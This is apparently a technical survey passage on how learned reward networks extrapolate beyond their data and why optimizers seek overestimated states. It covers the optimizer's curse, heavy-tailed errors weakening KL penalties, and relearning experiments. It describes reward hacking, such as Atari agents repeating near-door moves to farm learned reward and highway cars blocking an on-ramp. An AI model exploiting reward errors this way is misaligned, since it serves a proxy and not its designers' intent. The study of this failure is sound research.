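Suppose $b = 1$ and $g$ is about 5 for a typical training image. An unusual image for which $g$ is only 0.05 receives an output of 1.05, almost exactly the constant. If every pixel of that image became 1,000 times as bright, the output would be 51. The output therefore returns to the constant when an image's content changes, but follows a straight line when its magnitude changes. Kang and colleagues use this kind of network in their theoretical analysis, but they restrict inputs to a ball of radius 1, so no input can move far along a ray.

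Rocha and colleagues reconcile the findings similarly. They expect the predicted reward to grow without limit in networks with few inputs, an unbounded output and no normalization, and to return to the constant in networks with many inputs or with normalization. Their explanation fits the published results, but they did not run an experiment that varied these conditions one at a time.

How a reward network extrapolates therefore depends heavily on the form in which it receives the state. A position or velocity can go well beyond the training range, so the predicted reward may well grow linearly there. This growth can't continue indefinitely for images or for texts of limited length, because pixel values have a fixed maximum and the set of such texts is finite.

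### Where an optimizer goes

Suppose an agent in the running example chooses one position between 0 and 10 and receives the reward there. The table compares three networks that all fit the data perfectly but differ beyond $x = 2$. The first continues the line. The second follows $4 - 2e^{-(x-2)/2}$, which levels off at 4 as an S-shaped activation might. The third follows $1 + e^{-(x-2)}$, which returns to the average training reward of 1. The last two curves are illustrative.

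| Learned reward beyond $x = 2$ | Prediction at $x = 10$ | Position the agent chooses | Learned reward there | True reward there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues the line | 10 | 10 | 10 | -4 |
| Levels off at 4 | 3.96 | 10 | 3.96 | -4 |
| Returns to the average | 1.00 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With the true reward, the agent would choose $x = 3$ and receive 3.

The second network overestimates the reward at $x = 10$ by 8 instead of 14, but the agent ends up in the same place because the learned reward keeps rising slightly all the way there. A bound on the output therefore doesn't stop the agent from leaving the data if the bound is above the best reward it can get within the data.

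The third network also overestimates the reward at $x = 10$, by 5, but this does no harm because it still predicts a higher reward at $x = 2$. A real network's predicted reward would probably not peak exactly at the edge of the data. In this example, the peak could be as far out as $x = 4$ without a loss, since the true reward is at least 2 up to that point.

Returning to the average works well here because the agent can reach states covered by the data that are better than average. If all the covered states it could reach were below average, it would prefer unfamiliar ones. For example, if it could choose only between positions up to 0.5 and position 10, it would go to 10, where the learned reward is 1 instead of at most 0.5.

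### Regression, comparisons and discriminators

Most of this evidence comes from mathematical functions, image classification and similar tasks. In one experiment by Kang and colleagues, however, a network predicted rewards. For each image, it predicted the reward for naming each possible class (1 if correct, -4 if wrong) and for declining to answer (always 0). With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any given class is $0.1 \cdot 1 + 0.9 \cdot (-4) = -3.5$. As the images became noisier, the predicted rewards for naming a class moved toward this average, and the agent declined to answer more often. An ordinary classifier in the same tests almost never declined.

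The agent in this experiment chose an answer to each image but could not choose the image, so the experiment didn't test what happens when an optimizer searches for the states with the highest predicted reward. None of the works on extrapolation cited here includes a test of a Bradley-Terry reward network or of a discriminator whose output serves as a reward, so we have to use the loss functions to derive what their results imply for these cases.

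When a reward network is trained by regression, the constant prediction with the lowest training loss is the average label, which depends on which states people chose to label. If 99 of 100 labeled states are failures with a reward of 0 and one is a success with a reward of 1, the predicted reward of unfamiliar states drifts toward 0.01. If 90% of the labeled states are successes, it drifts toward 0.9, almost the reward of a success. Adding failures to the data therefore lowers the predicted reward of unfamiliar states, even if they look nothing like those failures. If the network instead extrapolates linearly, the average label matters less than the slope at the edge of the data.

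When a reward network is trained on Bradley-Terry comparisons, no single constant output is best, because comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point. If the output is $g(x) + b$, where $b$ is the last layer's bias, $b$ cancels out of every comparison, so nothing pulls it toward the average reward of the covered states.

In the running example, $g(x) = x + k$ fits comparisons between 0 and 2 equally well for any number $k$. If the signal from an unfamiliar state fades completely, $g$ is 0 there and the state receives a reward of $b$. The covered states receive between $b + k$ and $b + k + 2$. With $k = -1$, the unfamiliar state is exactly average. With $k = -3$, it scores higher than every covered state, and the agent leaves the covered states even though the network has returned to the constant $b$. Training might produce a harmless value of $k$, but the comparison loss doesn't require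 one. Shifting the finished reward to a mean of zero doesn't help, since it changes every state's reward by the same amount.

If the network continues the line instead, it predicts that people would prefer $x = 10$ to $x = 2$ with a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-8})$, or 99.97%. Under the true reward, the probability is about 0.25%. The error can be even larger if the answers are noiseless, because a steeper line then always fits the comparisons better. The slope and the predicted reward at $x = 10$ can therefore keep growing for as long as training continues.

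**Discriminators.** If expert data and policy data have equal weight in the loss, the discriminator's best constant output is $D = 0.5$. The common reward $\log D - \log(1 - D)$ is then 0, between the positive rewards of inputs classified as expert data and the negative rewards of those classified as policy data. An agent that can reach expert-like states therefore has no reason to prefer unfamiliar ones. If expert data has only 10% of the total weight, the best constant is $D = 0.1$ and the reward falls to about -2.2.

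Hein and colleagues describe the opposite case. They prove that, under a mild condition on the weights, a ReLU classifier's probability for one class approaches 100% along almost every ray from the origin. With two classes, the difference between the class outputs changes linearly with distance far out on the ray, so it goes to plus or minus infinity unless its slope is zero. The theorem doesn't determine which class wins, so the discriminator may assign a distant state a probability near 100% or near 0% of having come from the expert.

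For a discriminator with $D = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, the commonly used reward equals $z$, the network's output before it is converted into a probability. Suppose that $z = x - 1$ fits the data between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$. If the network extends this line to $x = 10$, then $z = 9$. The discriminator assigns a 99.99% probability that this state came from the expert, and the reward of 9 is nine times the highest reward in the data. Using $\log D$ as the reward would cap it at 0, but the agent would still choose $x = 10$ because $\log D$ increases with $z$.

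Hein and colleagues contrast this with radial basis function networks, whose output is a sum of bumps centered on the training points. Each bump fades with distance, so a two-class network of this type returns to a probability of 50% and a discriminator reward of 0 far from the data.

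## Why optimization selects overestimated states

A reward network can be right on average about unseen states and still mislead an agent, because the agent does not visit an average state. It goes where the learned reward is highest, and that is more likely to be a state where the network's error is positive. Write the learned reward as the true reward plus an error:

$$\hat r(s) = r(s) + e(s)$$

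Suppose the network's error $e(s)$ at every state has a mean of zero over many training runs. The mean error at the state the agent chooses is still positive.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect in business decisions, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof, which carries over to rewards. Let $\hat s$ be the state with the highest learned reward and $s^*$ the state with the highest true reward. Then

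$$\hat r(\hat s) - r(\hat s) \;\ge\; \hat r(\hat s) - r(s^*) \;\ge\; \hat r(s^*) - r(s^*)$$

The first step holds because no state has a higher true reward than $s^*$, and the second because no state has a higher learned reward than $\hat s$. The right-hand side is the error at $s^*$. Its mean is zero, since the choice of $s^*$ does not depend on the errors. The mean error at $\hat s$ is therefore at least zero, and it is positive if errors sometimes give another state a higher learned reward than $s^*$. The proof does not require normal or independent errors.

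The size of the effect depends on how many options there are and how much they differ. With independent standard normal errors and equal true values, the highest of three estimates is too high by 0.85 on average, and the highest of ten by 1.54. Real differences between the options reduce the effect. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, put the average overestimate for three options at 0.54 if their true values are 1 apart and at 0.07 if they are 3 apart. (The original article gave lower figures because of an error in the simulation.)

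### From ten unseen states to a million

Suppose the best state within the data has a true reward of 1, which the network predicts correctly. Every state outside the data has a true reward of -1, and the network's prediction for each has an independent standard normal error. The agent can choose any state.

| Off-support states | Expected highest learned reward among them | Probability that the agent chooses one | Expected true reward |
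|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -1.00 | 2% | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 21% | 0.59 |
| 100 | 1.51 | 90% | -0.80 |
| 1,000 | 2.24 | nearly 100% | -1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.86 | nearly 100% | -1.00 |

The network is equally accurate in every row, and only the number of states available to the agent changes. The highest error grows slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of states, but the agent chooses a state outside the training data once that error exceeds 2.

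Even with one off-support state, the error is large when the agent moves there, because it does so only if the error exceeds 2, and errors above 2 average 2.37. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) makes the same point about proposed changes to an AI system. If a change has a true effect of $-e$ and its measurement has an unbiased normal error with standard deviation $e$, developers who accept only changes with a positive measured effect will overestimate the accepted changes by about $1.53e$ on average.

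An overestimated state can still be a good choice if the true rewards of off-support states vary. Let $h^2$ be the share of the variance in learned rewards that comes from differences in true reward, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the learned rewards, and $\kappa_n$ the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal numbers. A formula from *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* then gives the expected overestimate at the top of $n$ states as

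$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_n$$

while the other part of the lead, $h^2\sigma\kappa_n$, is real. If true rewards have a mean of -1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors also have a standard deviation of 1, then half of the lead is real. The best of 1,000 states has an expected learned reward of 3.58 and an expected true reward of 1.29, so the agent gains by leaving the data even though the network overestimates its destination. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3, the learned reward rises to 9.25 and the true reward falls to about 0.

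### Errors that states share

A neural network's errors are unlikely to be independent, because similar states share most of the computation. Smith and Winkler expected correlated errors to reduce the optimizer's curse. In an example that Ben-Haim reproduces, two options have equal true values, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time. If the errors are always equal, this happens only 50% of the time, and the chosen option's estimate is right on average.

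The shared error in a reward network may affect only off-support states, in which case it does not cancel when the agent compares them with states in the data. If any two off-support errors in the earlier example have a correlation of 0.9, the expected highest learned reward among a million states falls from 3.86 to 0.54, the same as among ten states with independent errors. But the agent leaves the data about 31% of the time, because the shared part of the error sometimes raises the learned rewards of all million states at once. With perfect correlation, this probability falls to 2%.

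Correlation therefore makes failure less frequent in this example, but it makes overestimated states easier to find. If a network extends a rising line in the wrong direction, it scores a whole region too high, and an agent can reach that region by following the slope.

### How the return multiplies an error

If an agent can stay in a state forever, the return multiplies an error in that state's reward by $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9 and 100 for 0.99.

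With a discount factor $\gamma$ close to 1, an agent may cross many low-reward states to reach a distant one whose reward is overestimated. Suppose the agent is at the best state in the training data, where the reward is 1 per step. Ten steps away is a state outside the data with a learned reward of 2.24 per step, and each step on the way there has a learned reward of -1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the learned return is 10 for staying and about 1.3 for leaving, so the agent stays. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the learned returns are 100 for staying and about 193 for leaving, so the agent leaves. If the true reward is -1 both on the way and at the destination, its true return is -100.

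Reward errors matter much less if the agent has to keep moving through new states, because independent errors partly cancel. The average of 100 independent standard normal errors has a standard deviation of only 0.1. A short loop that the agent can repeat works like a state where it can stay, because the same errors recur on every pass. One overestimated loop can therefore outweigh many accurate rewards elsewhere.

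### The tail of the error distribution

The standard deviation describes the typical size of errors, but an optimizer selects states with unusually large ones. If the errors in the example with true rewards of -1 follow a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the expected highest learned reward is about 7 among 1,000 states and about 80 among a million. For normal errors with the same standard deviation, it is 2.24 and 3.86.

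In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study the expected true reward of items whose learned reward exceeds a threshold, as that threshold rises indefinitely. They assume that the error in the learned reward is independent of the true reward. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true reward, the expected true reward returns to its average over all items, because an extreme learned reward almost always comes from an extreme error. If the error has a very light tail and the true reward has no upper limit, the expected true reward grows without limit.

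Heavy tails also weaken a common safeguard, a penalty on KL divergence. This divergence measures how far a policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting policy. Suppose that under the starting policy, a score exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$. A policy that raises the probability of scores above 1,000 to 0.001 increases the mean score by about 1.5, with a divergence of about 0.013. For standard normal scores, raising the mean by 1 requires a divergence of at least 0.5. Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores are heavy-tailed, some policies reach any desired mean score with arbitrarily small divergence.

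When they sampled scores from two open reward models for language, the distributions mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case in which the inputs were random tokens. This evidence is limited, since their largest samples contained 30,000 texts and reveal little about errors that occur once in a million. (Later sections discuss the much higher scores that a deliberate search can find.)

Even when errors have light tails, optimizing the score can fail to find states with high true reward if the errors depend on the true reward. In an example based on one by Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is between -1 and 1 but is zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of true reward. About one draw in 800 is a mediocre state, with true reward between -1 and 1, that is overestimated enough to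 score above 6, while only about one in a billion is an excellent state whose true reward is above 6. Even an optimizer that selects very strongly for the score will therefore almost always get a mediocre state. A reward network may behave similarly if its training data cover excellent states well and mediocre ones badly.

### Low error on the data and high regret

Regret is the true return of the best policy minus that of the policy the agent chose. For a single choice of state, let $\pi^*$ be the best policy and $\hat\pi$ the one that maximizes the learned reward. Since $\hat\pi$ has at least as much learned reward as $\pi^*$,

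$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r - \hat r] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r - r]$$

The first term is the underestimation of the best policy, and the second is the overestimation of the chosen one. Both are averages over the states that a policy chooses, whereas a held-out test averages over the data. Suppose a policy chooses no state more than $C$ times as often as the data contain it. Its average error is then at most

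$$\sqrt{C}\cdot\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\left[(\hat r - r)^2\right]}$$

Suppose a state makes up one millionth of the data, the network overestimates its reward by 10, and all other predictions are correct. The mean squared error is 0.0001, which looks excellent. A policy that always chooses this state has $C = 1{,}000{,}000$, so the bound is $1{,}000 \cdot 0.01 = 10$, which equals the network's error on that state. If the state never occurs in the data, $C$ is infinite and the bound provides no guarantee. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a coverage argument of this type to turn prediction error into a bound on regret. It first subtracts each prompt's average reward from the rewards of its responses, because shifting them all by the same constant doesn't change which response scores highest.

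A small enough error does guarantee low regret if every state makes up at least a share $p$ of the data, because $C$ is then at most $1/p$. The rarer the rarest state is, the smaller the error must be, and tasks with many states have very rare ones.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how a model can have a tiny error and almost the maximum possible regret. The decision is a number $t$ between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises steadily from 0 at $t = 0$ to 1 at $t = 0.99$, then drops to 0 at $t = 1$. The data are unlimited, noiseless and spread evenly across the range, but the model can only fit a straight line through the origin. Its mean squared error is about 0.003. The optimizer chooses $t = 1$, where the model predicts 0.995 and the true outcome is 0. More data would not help, because a straight line cannot represent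 the drop.

Bastani and colleagues' second example uses a model family that contains the true model. A program assigns refugees to one of two locations, and nearly all past refugees went to the same one. The true outcome depends only on a personal trait, but the data make it hard to distinguish this from an effect that also depends on location. Regularization, a penalty on large weights, makes the model split the effect between the two explanations, so it predicts gains from matching people to locations. A second model trained on new data makes the same mistake. Every assignment is equally good, so the regret is zero, but the predicted gain does not exist. In a more realistic simulation with 43 locations, where again no assignment could raise expected employment, the predicted gains were around 60%.

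The bound on regret also explains why pessimism can help. If an estimate subtracts enough for uncertainty that it never exceeds the true reward, the overestimation term is at most zero, and the data only need to cover the best policy well. Zhu and colleagues prove that with such coverage, and rewards that are a weighted sum of known features, a pessimistic method's regret shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ comparisons. Their example with four actions shows that maximizing the ordinary estimate lacks this guarantee even with the same coverage.

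### Overestimated action values

Offline reinforcement learning has a closely related problem even when every recorded reward is correct. Many algorithms train a network $Q(s,a)$ to predict the return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. For a recorded move to $s'$ with reward $r$, the training target is

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The maximum includes actions never recorded in $s'$. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, note that errors on these actions need not be positive, but that maximization turns them into persistent overestimates. They also prove that Q-learning with a table of values, trained on fixed recordings, finds the optimal values for a different task. In that task, any unrecorded action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to that action's initial value in the table. Unseen entries in a reward table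 also keep their starting values.

Bootstrapping, the use of a network's own predictions as training targets, is a second way for overestimates to grow. Suppose a state always offers three equally good actions and the network makes fresh standard normal errors at every step. Taking the maximum of the three estimates adds 0.85 on average, and this overestimate becomes part of the next target. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bias builds up to about 84, even though every reward is correct. With a frozen reward network and an exact planner, reward errors of at most $\epsilon$ can change a policy's return by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Bootstrapped values have no such limit in general and can diverge.

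Fujimoto and colleagues observed unstable or diverging value estimates on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained a standard algorithm, DDPG, on three kinds of recordings: a varied set of a million steps, the experience of another agent learning at the same time, and a million steps from an expert. In the second case, both agents learned from identical data, but the one that did not collect it performed much worse in every trial. With expert data, the agent soon began choosing actions the expert would not have taken, because the network predicted high values for them.

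An agent can correct an overestimated action value by trying the action and receiving less reward than predicted. But if a frozen reward network overestimates a state's reward, the agent receives the same inflated reward on every visit. Both kinds of overestimation can affect an agent that learns offline from a learned reward.

### Whether networks are inherently optimistic

Trained agents often end up in states that the reward network scores too high, but a symmetry argument shows that networks have no general tendency to overestimate unfamiliar states. The argument applies to a network with a linear output layer whose starting weights are equally likely to be positive or negative. Reversing the sign of every label, or swapping the winner and loser of every comparison, produces the same distribution of trained networks with the sign of the output reversed. A tendency to overestimate an unseen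 state in one task therefore becomes an equal tendency to underestimate it in the mirrored task.

In the task with positions from 0 to 10, negating the true reward turns the overestimate into an underestimate. A network that continues the line from the data then predicts -10 at $x = 10$, where the true reward is 4. The agent stays at $x = 0$, receives 0 and never finds the better state, so someone watching it would not notice the error. Because trained agents seek out overestimated states and avoid underestimated ones, their behavior reveals more of the network's overestimates than its underestimates.

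However, real tasks are often not symmetric. If the data come mainly from successful behavior, a network that predicts the average label on unseen states overestimates most of them even before any optimization.

The experiments in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) help separate random errors from a general upward bias. The agent acts in a small simulated environment with two rooms and earns reward for staying in the inner room. The comparisons often cover the outer room poorly. The researchers froze each learned reward and computed a new policy for it. With single networks, some new policies did substantially better than the original policy, and almost as many did substantially worse, with a true return near zero. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original.

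Averaging reduces random errors but leaves a shared bias unchanged. In the earlier example, averaging five independent networks divides the standard deviation of the error by $\sqrt5$. The expected highest learned reward among the 1,000 off-support states then drops from 2.24 to 0.45, below the supported state's reward of 1. The success of averaging therefore suggests that most failures in this environment came from the optimizer selecting random errors. McKinney and colleagues also measured lower maximum rewards with the averaged networks, but caution that the result may not hold for larger tasks.

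## Experiments in games and simulated robots

In games and simulators, researchers know the true reward, so they can measure what happens when an agent maximizes a learned one. Many studies report only the score of the agent that trained alongside the reward network. That score can be high even if the network is wrong about most states, because the network only has to be right about the states the agent is currently visiting, and new labels keep correcting it.

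In relearning, a stricter test, researchers freeze the finished reward, train a new, randomly initialized policy on it, and measure that policy's true return. McKinney and colleagues call the original agent the sampler and the new one the relearner. They argue that a method whose reward works only for its sampler has not really learned a reward function, since people may want to reuse the reward with a better algorithm or a different kind of agent.

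An agent trained from scratch on the learned reward may find a state whose reward the network overestimates, so that its return is high under the learned reward but low under the true reward. It may also get stuck early because the learned reward gives an untrained agent no useful guidance, in which case both returns are low.

### Frozen rewards in nine Atari games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues ran a relearning test on nine games. Their agents first imitated recordings of a human player and then trained on a learned reward for 50 million steps. A program compared pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, and labelled the one with more game points as better. It supplied 500 labels at the start and 6,300 more during training. For the relearning test, they froze the reward network from the best run in each game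 and used it to train a new agent for 50 million steps.

Although their reward no longer changed during training, the new agents did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. With labels arriving throughout training, the original agents had averaged about 35,000, 3,000 and 52,000 points in these three games. With the frozen reward, the learned return rose dramatically while the game score collapsed. A weak optimizer can't explain the low scores, because the new agents did find behavior with a high learned reward. Ibarz and colleagues report no such collapse in Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q*bert or Seaquest.

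The researchers had picked the three failing games because they are hard to explore. Points are also rare in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, so many pairs of clips contained no points. The program labeled these pairs as ties, which provide little information about what earns points.

Ibarz and colleagues trace the exploits to the timing of the learned reward. A label applies to a whole clip of 25 steps, so the network can place the reward a few steps too early without changing the clip's total. Suppose an agent earns points by opening a door, and the network rewards the step just before the door opens. Every clip of a successful approach still has the right total. But an agent can collect the learned reward repeatedly by walking up to the door and back without opening it.

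An earlier check had missed the problem because it covered only states visited by the agents that had trained with the networks, and the new agent reached other states. The researchers had compared learned and true rewards on the earlier agents' play, summed over 25 and over 1,000 steps. The two agreed reasonably well in most games, and the network trained on the program's labels in Montezuma's Revenge also passed.

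When labeling continued during training, Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw the game score drop as the learned reward rose, especially if the labels contained mistakes. These drops were temporary because the exploit soon appeared in the clips being compared. The researchers found lasting exploitation only when the reward was frozen. The test is limited because the published curves of rising reward and falling score show one run per game, and each reward came from a single network, not an ensemble.

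### Comparisons from beginners and comparisons from experts

Christiano and colleagues produced the Pong agent that avoided losing points but never scored by collecting all comparisons at the beginning of training. They used the same number of labels as in the standard method, 700 for each simulated robot and 5,500 for each Atari game. A program again supplied the labels from the true reward, so there was no human error. The main difference from the standard method was which behavior the labels covered.

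The first clips come from an untrained policy, which loses almost every point in Pong, so they probably show many lost points and very few won ones. A network can learn from these clips that losing a point is bad, but they contain little evidence that winning one is good. If the network gives both a rally and a won point a reward of about zero, nothing the agent can do earns more learned reward than an endless rally. The true return of an endless rally is 0, while the standard method reached about 20 points. Endless rallies occurred only in some runs, and the experiment had three runs per game and five per robot.

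McKinney and colleagues found a failure when the data had the opposite gap. They used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that is rewarded for running forward and penalized for large actions. Each reward network learned from 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, collected in 50 rounds. The researchers varied only the sampler's total training, from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting, they learned ten reward functions and trained five relearners on each.

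Longer training improved the samplers but made the relearners worse, so choosing a reward by its sampler's score would have tended to pick one that was bad for reuse.

The training schedule may explain this. Each round added about 40 comparisons, and the sampler trained for 20,000 steps between rounds with a budget of 1 million steps, or 160,000 with a budget of 8 million. By step 160,000, the sampler with the smaller budget had contributed about 320 comparisons and the one with the larger budget only about 40. A sampler with a large budget therefore becomes skilled before it has produced many comparisons of clumsy behavior. An example dataset from an 8-million-step run consisted mostly of clips with a high true reward, while one from a 1-million-step run covered the range of rewards much more evenly.

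McKinney and colleagues suspect that the network then fits the differences among good runs and gives poor guidance to an agent that has just started learning. They did not test this directly, which they could have done by, for example, adding comparisons of clumsy behavior to the large-budget datasets. They also plotted only the relearners' true returns, so the results do not show whether the relearners got stuck or found states whose reward the network overestimates.

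The true reward in HalfCheetah is almost a linear function of the network's inputs, so a network that extrapolated linearly with the right coefficients would have been accurate everywhere. The failures show that even a very simple true reward doesn't guarantee accuracy outside the training data.

### Spurious rewards in grid worlds

Rewards outside the training data can be examined more closely in the two-room environment, a 20-by-20 grid in which a wall with a two-cell gap separates an inner room from an outer one. True rewards range from -1 to 10. The sampler trained for 500,000 steps, and the reward network learned from 2,500 comparisons of 30-step clips. A tenth of the comparisons came from random movement at the start, but coverage of the outer room was still often poor.

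McKinney and colleagues computed the relearners' policies directly, with a small bonus for randomness, so a relearner could not get stuck during training. If a relearner performed badly, the reward must therefore have been the cause.

The network received the agent's position as a list of 400 numbers, with a 1 for the current cell and a 0 for every other cell. This format has a consequence for cells that never appear in a comparison. Let $x_k$ be the input for cell $k$, $w_{jk}$ the weight from that input to unit $j$ in the first layer, and $z_j$ the unit's weighted sum. Each training input contributes

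$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_{jk}} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_j}\, x_k$$

to the gradient. If no clip includes cell $k$, then $x_k$ is always 0 and these weights keep their random starting values. The later layers do change, and when the relearner enters the cell, they turn the random signal into a reward. Some unvisited cells receive rewards above those of any cell in the data, and the best policy for the learned reward goes there.

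McKinney and colleagues built the ensemble by training each of the five networks on its own random resample of the comparisons, rescaling each network's outputs separately, and averaging the results. Averaging removed the relearning failures seen with single networks but hardly changed the samplers' performance, so evaluating only the samplers would have shown almost no benefit from the ensemble.

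This environment is close to ideal for averaging networks, because each network's starting weights for an unvisited cell are independent of the others'. Networks that take coordinates or images as input may share more of their errors. The HalfCheetah experiments used single networks, so it is unknown whether averaging would have helped there.

McKinney and colleagues got a different result in a smaller, 10-by-10 grid, where the agent started in one corner and earned a reward of 10 for reaching another. They again trained samplers for different numbers of steps, but training the samplers longer did not make the relearners significantly worse. The relearners did slightly better than their samplers. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a sampler in such a simple environment either finds the best policy in every round or fails to explore at all, which makes a gradual decline unlikely.

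The learned rewards did get worse as measured by EPIC distance, which compares two reward functions after removing differences in scale and potential shaping. Their distance from the true reward began to grow after about 400,000 steps, although the relearners performed as well as before.

### Wrong rewards that still train useful policies

In the two-goal grid of Michaud and colleagues, the learned reward similarly had the wrong values but still made reaching a goal the best choice. The researchers also tested learned rewards in the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest, with less clear results. They trained the networks by regression on the true reward, using recordings of an expert policy.

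The reward network's output depended mainly on the ball's position in Breakout and on the score display in Seaquest. The Seaquest display changes at the moment the agent earns a point, so the network could detect a reward from the change in those pixels alone. In Breakout the display changes one step too late to help. The researchers then removed the display from both games without retraining the networks. The Breakout network's output stayed the same, while the Seaquest network's output became much noisier.

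They also trained new policies for 10 million steps, with and without the display:

| Game | Score display | True return after training on the true reward | True return after training on the learned reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout | Removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest | Shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

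Michaud and colleagues conclude that a reward can lose its main feature and still train a better-than-random policy. But removing the display also hurt the policies trained on the true reward, even though the removal left that reward unchanged. The policy trained on the learned reward lost 37% of its return in Breakout, where the network's output was unaffected, and only 24% in Seaquest, where the output became noisy. The table therefore provides little evidence about how much damage the noisy reward did.

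The learned reward also performed much worse than the true one when the display was visible. Its training data came only from an expert, so a new policy started in states that the data may have covered poorly. McKinney and colleagues suspect the same gap in HalfCheetah, but the Atari experiment did not test for it.

Michaud and colleagues predict that their grid network would fail in an environment with an object that deletes the goal, but they did not run this experiment.

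### Repaired rewards and longer training

A reward network has less to extrapolate if it only corrects a reward that someone has already written. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, add a learned correction $g$ to a hand-written reward:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{hand}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

In one task, a program controls some of the cars on a simulated highway, and the hand-written reward is the average speed. A policy that maximizes this reward blocks the on-ramp with its cars so that merging traffic doesn't slow the highway down. In each round of repairing the reward, a simulated judge compares the current policy's behavior with that of a reference policy, so the new labels cover whatever flaw in the reward the current policy is exploiting.

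The training loss controls where the correction goes. Let $\tau^+$ be the preferred trajectory in a comparison, $\tau^-$ the rejected one, and $g(\tau)$ the discounted sum of corrections along a trajectory. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1\, \underset{\text{agree}}{\text{mean}}\left[g(\tau^+)^2 + g(\tau^-)^2\right] + \lambda_2\, \underset{\text{disagree}}{\text{mean}}\left[g(\tau^+)^2\right]$$

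where $L_{\text{pref}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss. The first mean runs over comparisons that the hand-written reward already gets right, and it keeps the correction small there. The second runs over comparisons that it gets wrong. It discourages raising the reward of the preferred trajectory but allows lowering that of the rejected one, so the correction mainly removes overestimates. Both weights shrink over the rounds, in case the hand-written reward was too low somewhere.

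Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then ran a relearning test on three tasks: the highway, lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic, and insulin doses for a simulated diabetes patient. New policies reached a nearly optimal true return in all three. The researchers also trained them for longer than the policies in the repair rounds. The extra training made no difference on the highway and improved the pandemic policy, but the true return in the insulin task eventually fell.

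They advise training a new policy for as many steps as the policies had during the repair. This plausibly helps because each round corrects only the exploits that a policy finds in that many steps, and a policy that trains for longer may find others. The advice amounts to early stopping, and it restricts one of the main uses of a learned reward, training a stronger agent later.

The repaired rewards held up better than the frozen rewards used in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The hand-written part of the repaired rewards may partly explain this, because it assigns sensible values to many states that no comparison covers. But the tasks and algorithms also differed, and the relearning test used only three random seeds and did not include rewards learned from scratch on the same tasks.

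### Rankings and better-than-demonstrator policies

Some agents trained on frozen reward networks clearly outperform the demonstrations those networks learned from. T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation) fits a reward network to pairs of ranked demonstrations with the Bradley-Terry loss, then trains a new policy on the learned reward. According to Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, this policy typically does significantly better than the best demonstration.

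D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation) needs no human ranking. It first trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations, then runs that policy with varying amounts of noise. At a noise level of 0.25, the policy takes a random action a quarter of the time. More noise usually means worse behavior, so D-REX ranks trajectories with less noise higher. The researchers generated 100 ranked trajectories per task, using one demonstration for each simulated robot and ten for each Atari game.

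Brown and colleagues explain in their Proposition 1 why rankings can help. Write $G(\pi)$ for the true return of a policy and $\hat G(\pi)$ for its learned return. The proposition states that there are tasks with an expert policy $\pi_E$, two other policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and a learned reward such that $\pi_E$ maximizes both $G$ and $\hat G$, but

$$G(\pi_1) \ll G(\pi_2) \quad\text{and}\quad \hat G(\pi_1) = \hat G(\pi_2)$$

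If the learned reward must also rank the expert first, $\pi_2$ second and $\pi_1$ last, then $\hat G(\pi_1) < \hat G(\pi_2)$, and the expert's policy is still the best.

For example, in a room with a goal and a pit, the true reward per step might be 1 at the goal, 0 on the floor and -5 in the pit. A demonstration in which the expert walks to the goal also fits a learned reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, which makes the pit as good as the floor. A new agent trained on that reward has no reason to avoid the pit before it has found the goal. Ranking a trajectory on the floor above one in the pit corrects this, but it doesn't determine the reward of a second pit that no trajectory enters.

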